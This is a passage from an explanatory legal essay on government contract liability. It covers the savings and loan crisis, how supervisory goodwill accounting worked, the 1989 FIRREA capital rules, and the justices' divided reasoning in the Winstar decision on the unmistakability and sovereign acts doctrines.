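The importance of a power does not determine whether a government can give it up. Marshall called taxation essential to the existence of government, yet the Court has repeatedly enforced tax exemptions that states granted in exchange for something of value.

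A government must use unmistakable language to bargain away a power, but *Providence Bank* and *Cherokee Nation* suggest that such language may not be sufficient. In *Providence Bank*, Marshall said only that he would not rule out a surrender of the taxing power, and in *Cherokee Nation* the Court left open whether the government could give up its navigation right at all. Burch thinks the reserved powers doctrine should be abandoned because it contradicts the unmistakability doctrine, which he reads as letting a government bargain away any power if its language is clear enough. The two doctrines would contradict each other if the Court had said that clear language can surrender any power, but it did not say so in either case.

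It is less clear whether the reserved powers doctrine limits federal contracts. The early cases concerned states. In *Winstar*, the government argued that the same logic applies to the United States, and the U.S. Supreme Court plurality replied, "This may be so". The plurality did not need to decide the question, because a promise to pay for losses does not limit the power to legislate.

### Is a special rule necessary?

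The main argument for the unmistakability doctrine is that it protects people who had no part in the bargain. If a legislature permanently exempts a bank from tax, later taxpayers must make up the lost revenue, and they cannot vote out the legislators who agreed to it. Burch adds that the doctrine lets the current majority replace outdated policies while still leaving the government a way to commit itself.

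The rule also keeps the government from surrendering its powers by accident. Taney doubted that the men who voted for bridge charters thought they were granting monopolies, since nobody had claimed one in forty or fifty years of similar charters. A company that relies on a particular law usually knows that it does, and can ask for a clause protecting it if the law changes. If the government refuses, the company finds out before it invests.

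Critics can reply that ordinary contract interpretation would serve the same purpose. Judges already look for what both sides meant, and they can consider that legislatures rarely intend to bind their successors. The Court wrote in the Binghamton case that judges should read legislative contracts liberally and fairly, without strained or artificial rules. A stricter test changes the outcome only where it rejects a promise that an ordinary reading would find, so some people will lose promises they really received.

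The older cases give the critics some support, because the government would probably have won most of them under ordinary contract principles. Marshall found nothing about tax in the bank's charter. Taney thought the bridge company's implied promise would have been hard to justify even between private individuals, given the 1792 law. *Merrion* is less obvious, since a private landlord could not add a charge that the lease left out. But a private landlord has no power to tax, and the result follows from ordinary principles if the tribe's role as landlord is kept separate from its role as a government, as Judge Nott had insisted for the federal government's two roles in 1865.

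The unmistakability rule is easiest to defend when a company wants an exemption from a law. If a judge wrongly finds an exemption, later legislatures lose a power for as long as the contract lasts, whereas wrongly denying one leaves the company with a loss it could have prevented by asking for clearer words. The argument is weaker when the company wants only compensation, because the legislature keeps its power whichever way the judge errs.

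## What did regulators promise the savings institutions, and what did Congress change?

In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded the savings institutions that later sued in *Winstar* to take over failing competitors by promising to count an accounting entry as capital. In 1989, Congress ordered the regulators to stop counting it. The institutions asked for compensation rather than an exemption from the new law.

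### How the thrifts failed

A thrift, or savings and loan institution, took deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice and used them to make fixed-rate home loans that lasted decades. When inflation and interest rates rose in the late 1970s, thrifts had to pay savers more, while their old mortgages still earned the old rates. A thrift that earned 8 percent on its mortgages and paid 12 percent on its deposits kept losing money.

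Some 435 thrifts failed between 1981 and 1983, the U.S. Supreme Court plurality wrote in *Winstar*. Only 143 had failed in the 45 years before 1980, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, which insures commercial banks.

At the end of 1982, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured thrift deposits up to $100,000 per account, had $6.3 billion in reserves. At that time, 415 thrifts were insolvent if goodwill and similar assets are excluded. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and urged the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated the thrifts and controlled FSLIC, to use methods that would not immediately add to the deficit.

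The Bank Board therefore looked for buyers. If a healthy thrift or a group of investors took over a failing one, depositors kept their accounts and FSLIC did not have to pay them. FSLIC drew up lists of possible buyers and held seminars for them. Between 1980 and 1986 regulators arranged more than 300 of these "supervisory mergers" and liquidated only 48 thrifts.

Few buyers would normally want a business that owes more than it owns. FSLIC contributed some cash, but not enough to fill the gap, so the regulators also offered favourable accounting.

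### How a loss became an asset

When a company pays $10 million for a business whose identifiable assets are worth $8 million, accountants record the other $2 million as an asset called goodwill. This usually makes sense, because the buyer presumably paid extra for something real, such as loyal customers. In a supervisory merger, the buyer paid by taking on the failing thrift's debts, and the goodwill was the amount by which those debts exceeded the value of the thrift's assets.

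Suppose a healthy thrift has $1,000 million in assets and $950 million in deposits, which leaves $50 million of capital to absorb losses. It takes over a thrift with $500 million in deposits and $500 million in old mortgages. The mortgages pay so little interest that they would sell for only $400 million. The rules require capital of 3 percent of assets.

| $ million | Buyer before | Failing thrift | Merged, no goodwill | Merged, with goodwill |
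|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and other real assets | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Supervisory goodwill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Deposits | 950 | 500 | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| Capital | 50 | −100 | −50 | 50 |

The merged thrift has capital of 3.3 percent and can keep making loans if goodwill is counted, but is otherwise insolvent from its first day. The $100 million goodwill entry would be worth nothing to depositors if the thrift closed, and the purpose of the capital requirement was to protect depositors and their insurer.

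The buyer could also report profits that it had not really made. The borrowers still owe the full $500 million, so the buyer can record the $100 million difference between that and the mortgages' market value as income over the life of the loans, say ten years. It must also write off the goodwill as an expense. If both take ten years, they cancel out. If the buyer can spread the goodwill over forty years, it records $10 million of income and only $2.5 million of expense each year for the first ten years, a gain of $7.5 million a year. It then records a $2.5 million expense every year for the next thirty years, which cancels the earlier gains.

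According to the FDIC, the Bank Board required thrifts to write off goodwill within ten years until July 1982, when it began to allow up to forty. Goodwill on thrifts' books rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up about two-thirds of the industry's capital under the regulators' rules.

Some buyers also received a "capital credit". If FSLIC put $20 million in cash into the merger above, the real gap would fall to $80 million. With a capital credit, the buyer could count the cash as capital and still record $100 million of goodwill, counting the same $20 million twice.

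Careful buyers had reason to get these terms in writing, because the regulations did not clearly state that goodwill counted as capital and regulators often changed the capital rules. In 1983 accounting standard-setters ruled out the mismatched write-off periods and the double counting for thrift mergers, so later buyers depended on regulators' willingness to depart from ordinary accounting.

### Three deals and their documents

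Glendale Federal, a profitable California thrift with a net worth of $277 million, made the largest of the three deals. In September 1981 First Federal of Broward County, in Florida, approached it about a merger. Broward's debts exceeded the fair value of its assets by more than $734 million. Glendale proposed to record the gap as goodwill and write it off over forty years, and the Bank Board approved the merger that November. If the FDIC's dates are right, forty years was well over the usual limit at the time, which suggests regulators made an exception.

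Glendale's main contract with the government, the Supervisory Action Agreement, did not mention goodwill, but one clause made the Board's resolutions and letters of the same date part of the agreement. The Board's resolution required a letter from Glendale's accountant setting out the goodwill and its write-off period. It also required Glendale to treat goodwill in line with a Board memorandum that allowed a buyer to record goodwill as an asset. Without that asset, the merger would have left Glendale insolvent by about $460 million.

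The Winstar deal was much smaller. In 1983 FSLIC invited bids for Windom Federal, a Minnesota thrift that would have cost the government about $12 million to liquidate. Private investors formed Winstar Corporation to buy it. They put in $2.8 million, FSLIC put in $5.6 million, and the parties agreed to write off the goodwill over 35 years. This time the regulators stated the write-off period directly in a letter issued with the 1984 contract.

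Winstar's contract also had a clause on accounting principles, which referred to the rules then in force "or as subsequently clarified, interpreted, or amended". The government argued that this left the buyer with the risk of new rules. The U.S. Supreme Court plurality answered that the sentence before the clause made the Board's resolution on the merger prevail over any conflicting regulation.

Statesman, an investor group from outside the industry, wanted only a subsidiary of an insolvent Florida thrift. FSLIC would help only if Statesman bought the whole thrift and three weak ones in Iowa. In the 1988 deal, Statesman contributed $21 million and FSLIC $60 million, of which $26 million counted as a capital credit. The parties agreed to write off the goodwill over 25 years. Even with this cash, the new thrift would have been insolvent by almost $9 million without the special accounting.

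Statesman had the clearest promise, because its contract stated that the $26 million "shall constitute regulatory capital". It had also agreed to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations, but the plurality read this as requiring Statesman to obey new capital rules, not as preventing it from claiming breach of contract.

The government argued that all these documents only described its policy at the time. That is hard to believe, because Glendale would then have been risking its survival on rules that the regulators could change the next day. In all three deals, the parties could change the promised treatment only by written agreement. Regulators also knew how to reserve the right to change the capital requirements without owing the buyer anything, because they had expressly done so in another merger.

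Still, the three buyers could have asked for much plainer wording. None of the contracts stated what the government would owe if Congress changed the capital rules, and the plurality found this surprising in deals so large and complex.

### Did the mergers save public money?

In 1982 FSLIC's director said that FSLIC-assisted mergers had historically cost about 70 percent as much as liquidation. Windom fits that claim, since FSLIC contributed $5.6 million and avoided an estimated cost of $12 million. By the end of the decade, most of that advantage had disappeared. According to FSLIC estimates published by GAO, Congress's audit agency, merging thrifts in 1985 cost 7 percent of their assets, while liquidating them would have cost 19.4 percent. For the first nine months of 1988, the estimates were 59 and 66.4 percent.

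GAO thought even the small gap in 1988 was probably too favourable to mergers. FSLIC left out tax breaks for buyers, which reduced its own payments but cost the Treasury money. GAO later estimated the tax benefits from the 1988 deals at $7 billion to $8 billion. FSLIC had also guaranteed buyers against losses on bad assets, and some of the new thrifts were so weak that they might need rescuing again. This criticism mainly concerned the heavily subsidized mergers of 1988, so it applies better to the Statesman deal than to the two earlier ones.

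Glendale's accountants estimated that liquidating Broward would have cost about $1.8 billion, of which FSLIC could have recovered only about $1 billion by selling assets. Compared with liquidation, the deal therefore seems to have saved the government around $800 million. The government might instead have kept Broward open and waited, and the sharp drop in interest rates in 1983 would have raised the value of Broward's old mortgages. The trial court found that Glendale had given the government a massive benefit, but the appeal court did not accept this, according to FindLaw's *The Continuing Cost of the S&L Crisis*.

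The accounting also made weak thrifts look sound. Regulators could act against a thrift only on the basis of its official capital, so they found it harder to stop losses early. A comparison of mergers with liquidations leaves out this cost. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess*, which covers 1985 to 1989, found that the cost of delay rose on average over the period.

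Curry and Shibut calculated in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* that cleaning up the thrift failures of 1986 to 1995 cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Supervisory goodwill probably accounts for a limited part of that. The FDIC blames most failures after 1982 on risky loans to property developers, which thrifts made after Congress and the states relaxed lending rules.

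### The 1989 Act

By 1988 FSLIC was insolvent by more than $50 billion. In August 1989 Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA). It abolished FSLIC and the Bank Board, moved deposit insurance to the FDIC, and created the Office of Thrift Supervision to regulate the industry.

FIRREA also required every thrift to hold core capital of at least 3 percent of its assets, and excluded goodwill from that capital. Thrifts could use supervisory goodwill to meet up to half of the requirement, but Congress phased out this allowance by 1995. In January 1990 the new regulator told thrifts to stop relying on any special capital or accounting treatment they had received earlier.

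In the example above, the merged thrift's capital would fall from $50 million to minus $50 million, though its loans and deposits had not changed. Its owners would have to raise more than $90 million to comply, or more than $70 million with the temporary allowance.

Members of Congress knew that the bill would break the merger agreements. Representative Henry Hyde warned that courts "could well construe these agreements as formal contracts". Hyde and Representative Quillen each proposed an amendment to protect thrifts that had received special treatment, and the House defeated both. Supporters of the bill didn't deny that regulators had made the agreements. Representative Gonzalez called them "bad deals", and Representative Rostenkowski said they were not "written in stone".

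Supporters of changing the rule had a reasonable case. Thrifts could not repay depositors with goodwill, and a House committee blamed much of the crisis on accounting that hid how little capital thrifts had. But the regulators knew what goodwill was worth when they offered it, and they used it because they were short of cash. A former chairman of the Bank Board told Congress in 1990 that goodwill had been "an indispensable tool".

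The new requirements quickly put many thrifts in breach of the law, and more than 500 reported failing at least one requirement. Some of the surviving thrifts gradually came into compliance. In December 1991, 248 of the remaining 2,096 thrifts still held $3.9 billion of the goodwill that qualified for the temporary allowance, according to GAO's *Qualifying Supervisory Goodwill* (1992). About one in eight of those 248 failed the core capital requirement even with the goodwill counted.

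Federal regulators seized and liquidated the Winstar and Statesman thrifts for failing to meet the new requirements. Glendale also fell short, but avoided seizure by raising a large amount of private capital. All three sued the United States for breach of contract. Curry and Shibut report that 141 buyers of thrifts had filed suits over the change by July 2000.

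## Why was the government liable in Winstar?

On July 1, 1996, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the United States had broken its contracts with three thrifts, Glendale, Winstar and Statesman, and owed them damages. The seven justices in the majority gave different reasons, and no opinion on the unmistakability doctrine or the sovereign acts doctrine got the five votes needed to become the opinion of the Court.

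The Court of Federal Claims found the government liable in 1992, but a panel of the Federal Circuit reversed in 1993 because the contracts did not unmistakably put the risk of new capital rules on the government. The full Federal Circuit reheard the case and ruled for the thrifts in 1995. It held that the unmistakability doctrine does not apply to suits for damages, and that FIRREA was not a public and general act because Congress had singled out supervisory goodwill. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review whether the contracts existed, so the justices mostly argued about its special defences.

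### Who joined what

Justice Souter announced the judgment. Justices Stevens and Breyer joined his whole opinion, and Breyer also wrote a separate opinion. Justice O'Connor joined all of Souter's opinion except two subsections on the sovereign acts doctrine. Justice Scalia, with Justices Kennedy and Thomas, agreed that the government was liable but rejected most of Souter's reasoning. Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented. Justice Ginsburg joined his dissent except for its discussion of the sovereign acts doctrine and its closing remarks.

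| | Souter, Stevens, Breyer | O'Connor | Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas | Rehnquist | Ginsburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the government liable? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Does the unmistakability doctrine apply? | No | No | Yes, but the promises satisfy it | Yes, and the promises fail it | Yes, and the promises fail it |
| Was FIRREA too self-serving to be a public and general act? | Yes | Did not join | Did not join | No | Did not join |
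| Does the sovereign acts defence fail because the government took the risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for different reasons | No | Did not say |

Five of the nine justices thought the unmistakability doctrine applied to these contracts, so Souter's best-known argument, that it did not apply, was a minority view. The government still lost because three of those five thought its promises were clear enough to satisfy the doctrine.

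Many summaries misstate how many justices supported Souter's reasoning. Route Fifty's *Latest decisions by Supreme Court are boon to contractors* (1996) called his opinion "one of the two majority decisions". A digest published by the Federalist Society counts both dissenters against his test for self-serving laws, though Ginsburg did not join that part of the dissent. Even Burch, who criticizes the opinions in detail, sometimes attributes the plurality's rule to "the Court". Souter may have encouraged the mistake by writing "we hold" when he spoke for only four justices.

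Besides the result, the seven agreed that the thrifts did not need a second promise that the government would keep its first. They also agreed that the sovereign acts doctrine gives the government no defence when it has accepted the risk of a change in its own laws, but they disagreed about how a court can tell that it has.

### Souter's theory of the promise

Souter wrote that nothing in the merger documents stopped the government from changing how it regulated thrifts, but that the agencies had bound themselves to count the goodwill. He read this commitment, like Holmes's promise of rain, as a promise to cover the buyers' losses if a new law prevented the agencies from keeping it. The government broke that promise when its regulators applied FIRREA's limits, and made the breach worse by seizing the Winstar and Statesman thrifts.

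The government replied that a contract can limit future regulation only in unmistakable terms. Souter answered that the thrifts were not asking for such a limit. They had not asked a court to block FIRREA or exempt them from it, and accepted that the agencies could not bind Congress.

Souter did not go as far as the Federal Circuit, since the Cherokee Nation had asked only for money and had still lost under the unmistakability doctrine. He asked whether enforcing the promise would in effect stop the government from using a sovereign power. A claim for a tax refund would do that, because the Treasury would keep none of the tax, and so would a claim like the Cherokee Nation's. A claim under a contract to sell food to the army clearly would not.

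FIRREA required thrifts to hold real capital, not to pay the government, and damages would not excuse them from that requirement. Souter considered the most generous possible award, in which the government made up a thrift's whole shortfall. In the example of the merged thrift with $100 million of goodwill, the government would replace the accounting entry with $100 million in cash. The thrift would then comply with the new rule, its depositors would have the protection Congress wanted, and only the Treasury would be worse off.

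Souter also thought the government's proposed rule would reach far beyond savings institutions. A new law can affect a contract to supply a programme that Congress later cuts, replace a public service with a private one, or sell surplus property. Under the government's rule, these contractors could lose their right to damages unless they had asked for it in unmistakable words. Damages are the ordinary remedy for breach, and few contractors think to ask for them expressly.

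Souter doubted that courts could limit the government's rule to contracts about regulation, because the agencies in this case were acting as both regulators and insurers. They set capital requirements to protect an insurance fund, much as a private insurer sets conditions in a policy, and they arranged the mergers to prevent claims on the same fund.

### Could the agencies make such a promise?

The government also argued that nobody had the authority to make the promises the thrifts relied on. On reserved powers, Souter again answered that a promise to cover losses left Congress free to set whatever capital requirements it liked.

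Souter gave the same answer to the argument from express delegation. The Supreme Court had written in 1908 that when a contract extinguishes a power of government, both the contract and the authority to make it must appear clearly and unmistakably. He thought this rule was irrelevant because the merger contracts extinguished no power.

The agencies still needed authority to commit public money, and Souter found it in three statutes. One gave FSLIC a general power to make contracts. A 1978 law let it guarantee a buyer against loss from merging with a failing thrift or taking on its debts, and a 1987 law confirmed that it could let thrifts count goodwill as capital. Scalia thought these statutes were enough even if the express delegation doctrine applied, so seven justices accepted the agencies' authority.

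Burch thinks this was the government's best defence and that it should have won. On his reading, the agencies had to honour the accounting terms only while a statute allowed them to, and FIRREA ended that permission. He thinks an agency should need more than an ordinary power to contract before it can make the Treasury liable when Congress reverses the agency's policy. Otherwise, unelected officials can make the government pay for a later Congress's decisions.

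This objection has some force, because none of the three statutes mentions losses caused by a later Act of Congress. But the 1978 law weakens it, because Congress had already decided that FSLIC could promise public money to cover a buyer's losses from a merger, and losing the goodwill was one of the largest losses a buyer could suffer. Souter also used the law to answer the complaint that damages would discourage useful regulation, because Congress had shown it was willing to pay.

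### Had Congress passed the law to help itself?

The government's last defence was that FIRREA was a public and general act. Souter rejected this defence on two independent grounds, and only Stevens and Breyer joined him on whether the Act was general.

Souter read the sovereign acts doctrine as leaving the government no better off than a private contractor, who cannot pass a law to get out of a bad bargain. He distinguished laws that are fairly free of government self-interest from those "tainted by a governmental object of self-relief". If a substantial part of a law's impact falls on the government's own contracts, he wrote, the government cannot use the law as a defence.

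Souter meant this as a middle course. The embargo in *Horowitz* had released the government from its duty to ship the silk, and he did not think such an incidental benefit should defeat the defence. But if the government's roles as contractor and lawgiver could never merge, as Rehnquist argued, a court would have no reason to ask whether a law was general. Souter also considered asking whether escaping contracts was the law's main purpose or effect, but thought judges would find that too hard to measure.

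The Court had no figure for how much money FIRREA would save the government on its contracts, so Souter used the debates in Congress as evidence of the law's effect. Supporters and opponents had both discussed the merger agreements at length. Legislators expected the Act to break many contracts, and Souter saw no reason to doubt them.

Rehnquist thought this would become a search for legislators' motives, however Souter described it. He noted that a law closing a tax loophole is also self-serving because it raises money. He considered FIRREA plainly general because it filled 372 pages, reorganized the regulation of the whole industry and applied the same capital rules to every thrift. Souter answered that Congress could hide any repudiation in a longer bill. He added that neither Rehnquist nor the government had shown how many of the thrifts that needed more capital had agreements with regulators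 and how many did not.

That figure would have mattered a good deal, and both sides' arguments are weaker without it. Souter's test depends on whether the effect on government contracts is "substantial", but he applied it without measuring that effect. A law may also fall heavily on government contracts for an innocent reason, such as the government having made many contracts on the subject. A regulator could then prevent a future reform from counting as general by signing enough agreements.

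Burch agrees that the defence should have failed, but thinks Souter overcomplicated an easy question. FIRREA specifically ended the accounting treatment that regulators had given these buyers, so the traditional test was enough to defeat the defence. Burch suspects that Souter reworked the doctrine to avoid endorsing a firm distinction between the government's sovereign and commercial roles. That distinction would have suggested a sensible limit for the unmistakability doctrine, but Souter had adopted a much narrower one.

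### A risk that everyone saw coming

O'Connor did join Souter's other answer on sovereign acts, which gave it four votes. Souter assumed for the sake of argument that FIRREA was a public and general act. Even then, on the parity reading, the government must prove the rest of the ordinary impossibility defence.

A party using that defence has to show that both sides had assumed the obstacle would not arise. The government could hardly show this, since the rules on thrift capital had changed three times in 1982 alone. It had argued in its own brief that it was unreasonable to expect the rules to stay the same. At oral argument, its lawyer answered "Exactly" when a justice asked whether tighter capital rules were the very event the parties had assumed might happen.

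The defence also fails if the contract puts the risk on the party who wants to be excused, and Souter thought these contracts did so. He did not think it mattered that the agencies could not control Congress, because people often promise to pay for events outside their control. He mentioned a clause, required by federal rules in certain fixed-price service contracts, that makes one part of the government bear the cost of another part's sovereign act. Under the clause, the agency pays the contractor more if the Labor Department raises the wages and benefits that the contractor must pay its workers.

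Foreseeability can help either side, depending on the starting assumption. Ordinary contract law tends to put a foreseen risk on the party who made the promise. But a government lawyer could argue just as logically that the thrifts also foresaw new capital rules and could have asked for a clause about them. Burch similarly writes that people who deal with the government should allow for new policies when deciding how much to rely on old ones.

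Much of the disagreement in *Winstar* is therefore about how to interpret a contract's silence. Souter interpreted it as the law would in a contract between two companies. Rehnquist interpreted it in the government's favour, and complained that under Souter's approach courts would almost always find that the government had accepted the risk when it contracts about regulation. Souter did write that the government might be able to prove impossibility in another case of this kind.

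### Breyer and the sale of oil

Breyer joined Souter's opinion because he thought it was basically consistent with his own understanding. He doubted that the unmistakability doctrine was a separate rule for most contracts. He thought judges should look for what the parties intended, using the words of the contract and the circumstances.

Breyer's example resembles the sale of generators with an emissions bill pending. An agency sells surplus oil, the shipment date is critical, and both sides know that an environmental bill could block the shipment. Breyer thought the government should have to pay if a private seller would. He accepted that a judge might infer less from a government's silence than from a company's, because governments are less likely to insure their partners against new laws, but he considered this an application of ordinary contract law to an unusual party.

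Breyer argued that the earlier cases did not conflict with his view. In *Merrion* and the Cherokee case the documents were silent, so the claimants had little evidence of any promise, and in *Bowen* Congress had kept the right to amend the statute. The claimants in all three cases also argued that the government had given up a power, whereas the thrifts only wanted compensation for the government's use of one. In *Lynch* and in a 1935 case about bonds payable in gold, the Court had protected people with government contracts without requiring an unmistakable promise.

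He also argued from the Tucker Act, which allows suits on implied as well as express contracts. A court can find an implied contract from the parties' conduct alone. He thought Congress would hardly have allowed such suits if it had expected courts to enforce only unmistakable promises.

The government had argued that large awards deter regulation and so limit its sovereignty. Breyer replied that this argument would apply to any debt, because paying a debt always leaves less money for other purposes. A rule that depended on the size of the award would be hard to defend, and the Court had already rejected the idea that Congress may repudiate its debts to save money.

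Rehnquist objected that if the parties' intention decides the case, a court must find as a fact that the government intended to pay for a change in the law. The lower courts had found a promise of favourable accounting, not a promise to pay for a change in the law. Breyer admitted that a promise to pay might seem unlikely in such a risky and heavily regulated business, but he relied on Souter's reading of the documents to show that the government had made one. Rehnquist thought Souter had supplied that promise as a matter of law.

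### Scalia's clear promise

Scalia thought the unmistakability doctrine applied and the thrifts had satisfied it. He treated the doctrine as a presumption about what the parties to a contract mean. Private parties implicitly promise not to obstruct their own contracts, but nobody would assume that a government makes that promise about every law it might pass, so a contractor has to show that it did.

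The thrifts could show that the government had bound itself because they had bargained for the regulatory treatment itself. Scalia wrote that if the government had committed itself to the accounting treatment only until it changed its mind, it had promised nothing. Rehnquist had quoted Holmes's saying that people must turn square corners when they deal with the government, and Scalia replied that they need not "turn them twice". He could not imagine what further assurance the thrifts might have asked for, except a promise that the government would keep its promise.

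Rehnquist answered that the thrifts had received something even if the treatment could end at any time. Counting goodwill for a year or two would keep a failing thrift open that long. Scalia accepted that this would have been valuable, but found no short-term promise in the contracts, which set write-off periods of 25, 35 and 40 years. In his view, the government had either promised the treatment for those periods or promised nothing about the future.

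That is a strong reading of the documents, but it requires less than the word "unmistakable" suggests. Rehnquist objected that Scalia had inferred the government's commitment from a promise and a payment, as courts do with private parties. He also noted that the lower courts had never looked for an unmistakable promise, because they thought the doctrine did not apply. He would at least have sent the case back for them to look for one.

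Scalia's presumption still decides some cases. Horowitz bought silk and a promise of shipment, not a promise about how the government would regulate freight, so a general embargo would still excuse the government. *Bowen* is harder to reconcile with Scalia's reasoning. California's right to leave Social Security was also a promise about how the government would treat the state, yet California lost. Congress's express right to amend the statute may explain the difference, but Scalia did not discuss the case.

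He thought the sovereign acts doctrine added little or nothing. If a contract clearly puts the risk of new laws on the government, the government cannot then use a new law as an excuse. He observed that the Court had decided both *Lynch* and the gold bond case without mentioning *Horowitz*. In both cases, as in 1989, Congress had set out to cancel the main thing the other side had bargained for.

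### Rehnquist's objections

Rehnquist accused the plurality of replacing a settled rule with a distinction that no earlier case had drawn. The Cherokee Nation and some of the public employers in *Bowen* had wanted compensation, but in neither case did the Court say that the unmistakability doctrine applied because awarding the money would amount to an injunction.

He also thought the distinction came at the wrong stage. The unmistakability doctrine is a rule for reading contracts, so a judge needs it when deciding what the government promised. Under Souter's approach, the judge must first know whether the damages would amount to an exemption, but courts calculate damages only after finding a breach, and nobody had yet calculated them in *Winstar*.

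Rehnquist used a 1908 tax case to show how lawyers would exploit this. St. Louis had let street railway companies use its streets in return for fees that included $25 a year for each car. The city later added a tax based on the number of passengers, and the companies sued unsuccessfully to stop it. Rehnquist predicted that in future, lawyers for such companies would say the city had implicitly promised not to change the tax, ask for damages, and get the same result without satisfying the doctrine. He said this had an "Alice in Wonderland aspect".

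Souter's answer to that example was that damages equal to the tax would be a refund, and he had already written that refund claims must satisfy the unmistakability doctrine. His answer to the objection about timing is less complete. A judge can usually see from the complaint whether a claimant wants its own payments back, but other claims are harder to sort because the judge must decide the law's purpose. Souter thought that paying for a thrift's missing capital would not block FIRREA, because the Act's purpose was to protect the insurance fund. If the purpose had been to make weak thrifts close, the same payment would have defeated it.

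Rehnquist also objected under the Tucker Act, which covers contracts that a court infers from the parties' conduct but not obligations that the law imposes regardless of their intent. He thought a promise to insure the thrifts, which none of the documents contained, looked like an obligation of the second kind. Souter replied that a party who breaks a contract normally owes damages even if the contract does not provide for them. That is the usual rule, but it applies here only if the government's promise covered the period after the law changed, which was the point in dispute.

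### Is every promise a risk-shifting promise?

Scalia's main objection to the plurality was that almost every contract can be called risk-shifting, because on Holmes's view a promise to do something is only a promise to pay damages if you don't do it. He reasoned that if shifting risk were enough to avoid the unmistakability doctrine, the doctrine would hardly ever apply.

If the timber company's lease does not mention new laws and Congress lowers the limit from 10,000 trees a year to 4,000, the company can argue that the government accepted the risk of being unable to honour the lease. The right to cut is enough to support this argument, even without a clause about risk. Scalia is correct that describing the government's promise as an acceptance of risk does not distinguish this lease from one with an express promise to pay $40 a tree.

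However, calling a contract risk-shifting does not create a promise. The Providence Bank's charter contained no promise about tax, so the state had no such promise to break. Souter also required that payment not block the use of a sovereign power, which excludes some claims that the risk-shifting label would allow. For example, a timber company could recover for a new limit on cutting but not for a new logging tax.

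Scalia relied on a similar distinction. In rejecting the reserved powers defence, he wrote that the doctrine had no force against a claimant who sought only damages rather than trying to stop the government from acting. Souter pointed out that this closely resembled the analysis Scalia had rejected a few pages earlier. If seeking only damages matters to whether the government has surrendered a power it cannot give up, it is hard to see why it would not also matter to whether the government has surrendered a power at all.

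The objection is right only in that Souter left the unmistakability doctrine with very little scope. It would still apply to requests for injunctions, refunds of payments to the government, and cases like the Cherokee riverbed dispute. Burch thinks such claims will be extremely rare, because claimants choose how to present their losses. Souter's distinction is sound if the doctrine's only purpose is to keep Congress free to legislate. It is much weaker if the doctrine also protects taxpayers, since a $5 million refund and $5 million in compensation cost them the same.

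Breyer's oil sale shows how much the choice of theory can matter. Suppose the parties know about an environmental bill, which then becomes a general law and delays the shipment. The buyer loses $200,000, and the contract contains a delivery date but no clause about new laws. Breyer would make the government pay if a private seller would have to. Souter would probably reach the same result, because the parties knew about the bill. Scalia would presume that the government had not promised to refrain from passing laws that interfere with the contract, and a delivery date alone does little to rebut that presumption. Rehnquist would excuse the government because the law is general. If O'Connor and Stevens had followed Souter, and Ginsburg had again applied the unmistakability doctrine strictly, the buyer would probably have lost five to four, although the thrifts won seven to two.

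### Who should pay for a change of policy?

The justices and their critics also disagreed about whether compensation is good policy. Souter thought it unfair for the government to shift the cost of a new law onto its contractors after agreeing to bear that cost itself. He also argued that unreliable promises raise the prices the government pays, and cited Brandeis's remark in *Lynch* that public debtors, like private ones, must strictly fulfill their contracts to maintain their credit.

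Suppose a regulator offers a buyer accounting treatment worth $100 million, and both think there is a 20 percent chance that Congress will end it. If the government must pay damages, its expected cost is $20 million. If it doesn't have to pay, a careful buyer will ask for about $20 million more in cash at the start, and probably extra for bearing the risk. The government then saves nothing on average, and the buyer bears a risk that the government can influence but the buyer can't. Congress may also be more likely to end the treatment if the government owes no damages for doing so.

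Rehnquist answered that the government had always made contracts under the unmistakability doctrine and that, as far as he knew, the number of bidders had not fallen. Neither he nor Souter offered figures. The number of bidders is also a poor test, because bidders who distrust a promise can still bid and charge more.

The case against compensation is strongest when officials offer promises in place of money they don't have, as the thrift regulators did. Taxpayers who had not agreed to the deals paid for them later. Rehnquist defended the strict rule as a way to protect taxpayers from the poor judgment of the countless officials who can sign contracts for the government.

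Burch argues that the ruling mainly harms democratic government. In his view, the plurality reversed the traditional presumption, so the government is now presumed to promise damages whenever it changes a policy reflected in an agreement. He argues that a majority that wants to replace a failed policy must then compensate everyone who relied on it, giving a windfall to people who should have expected change. Burch also worries that lawyers will extend the rule to ordinary licences and permits. This seems exaggerated for ordinary permits, since a permit holder must still prove that the government made a contract. But agencies do make policy through agreements, and it is not always obvious which ones are contracts.

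In *Governmental Liability for Breach of Contract*, Daniel Fischel and Alan Sykes call the *Winstar* decision "quite mistaken from an economic standpoint", though they deny that existing law as a whole is ideal. They argue that some of the government's special defences stop interest groups from using long contracts to protect favours that harm the public. They suggest that other defences keep the government from giving up its ability to respond to new information.

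Those benefits have to be weighed against the harm distrust does. The first argument doesn't fit the thrift mergers neatly, because regulators had promoted such deals to solve a problem of their own. The argument about new information fits better, because the 1980s had shown how dangerous false capital was. But liability for damages did not prevent Congress from acting on what it had learned.

Wickelgren (2001), in *Damages for Breach of Contract*, considers how officials who fear losing power may write contracts that their successors will find hard to change. Suppose a government wants a large dam and expects the next government to shrink it. If that government would have to repay what the builder has spent, the outgoing one can make the project larger now so that it is more expensive to cut back. Wickelgren concludes that ordinary contract damages make this problem worse.

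Reliance damages repay what a claimant spent because of the promise, while expectation damages give the claimant what it would have gained if the other side had performed. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued for limiting the government's liability to reliance, which would reduce what later taxpayers owe when a policy changes. Wickelgren finds that reliance damages distort the outgoing government's choices more than expectation damages do. Reducing what the successor owes may therefore encourage the outgoing government to undertake a larger and more wasteful project.

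On the other side, Nibley and Totman argue that the government has the right, and good reason, to shed its sovereignty when it contracts. Souter made a related point when he described the power to make binding contracts as part of sovereignty. A government that can always escape its commitments lacks that power, because nobody will rely on its promises unless they can enforce them when keeping them becomes inconvenient.

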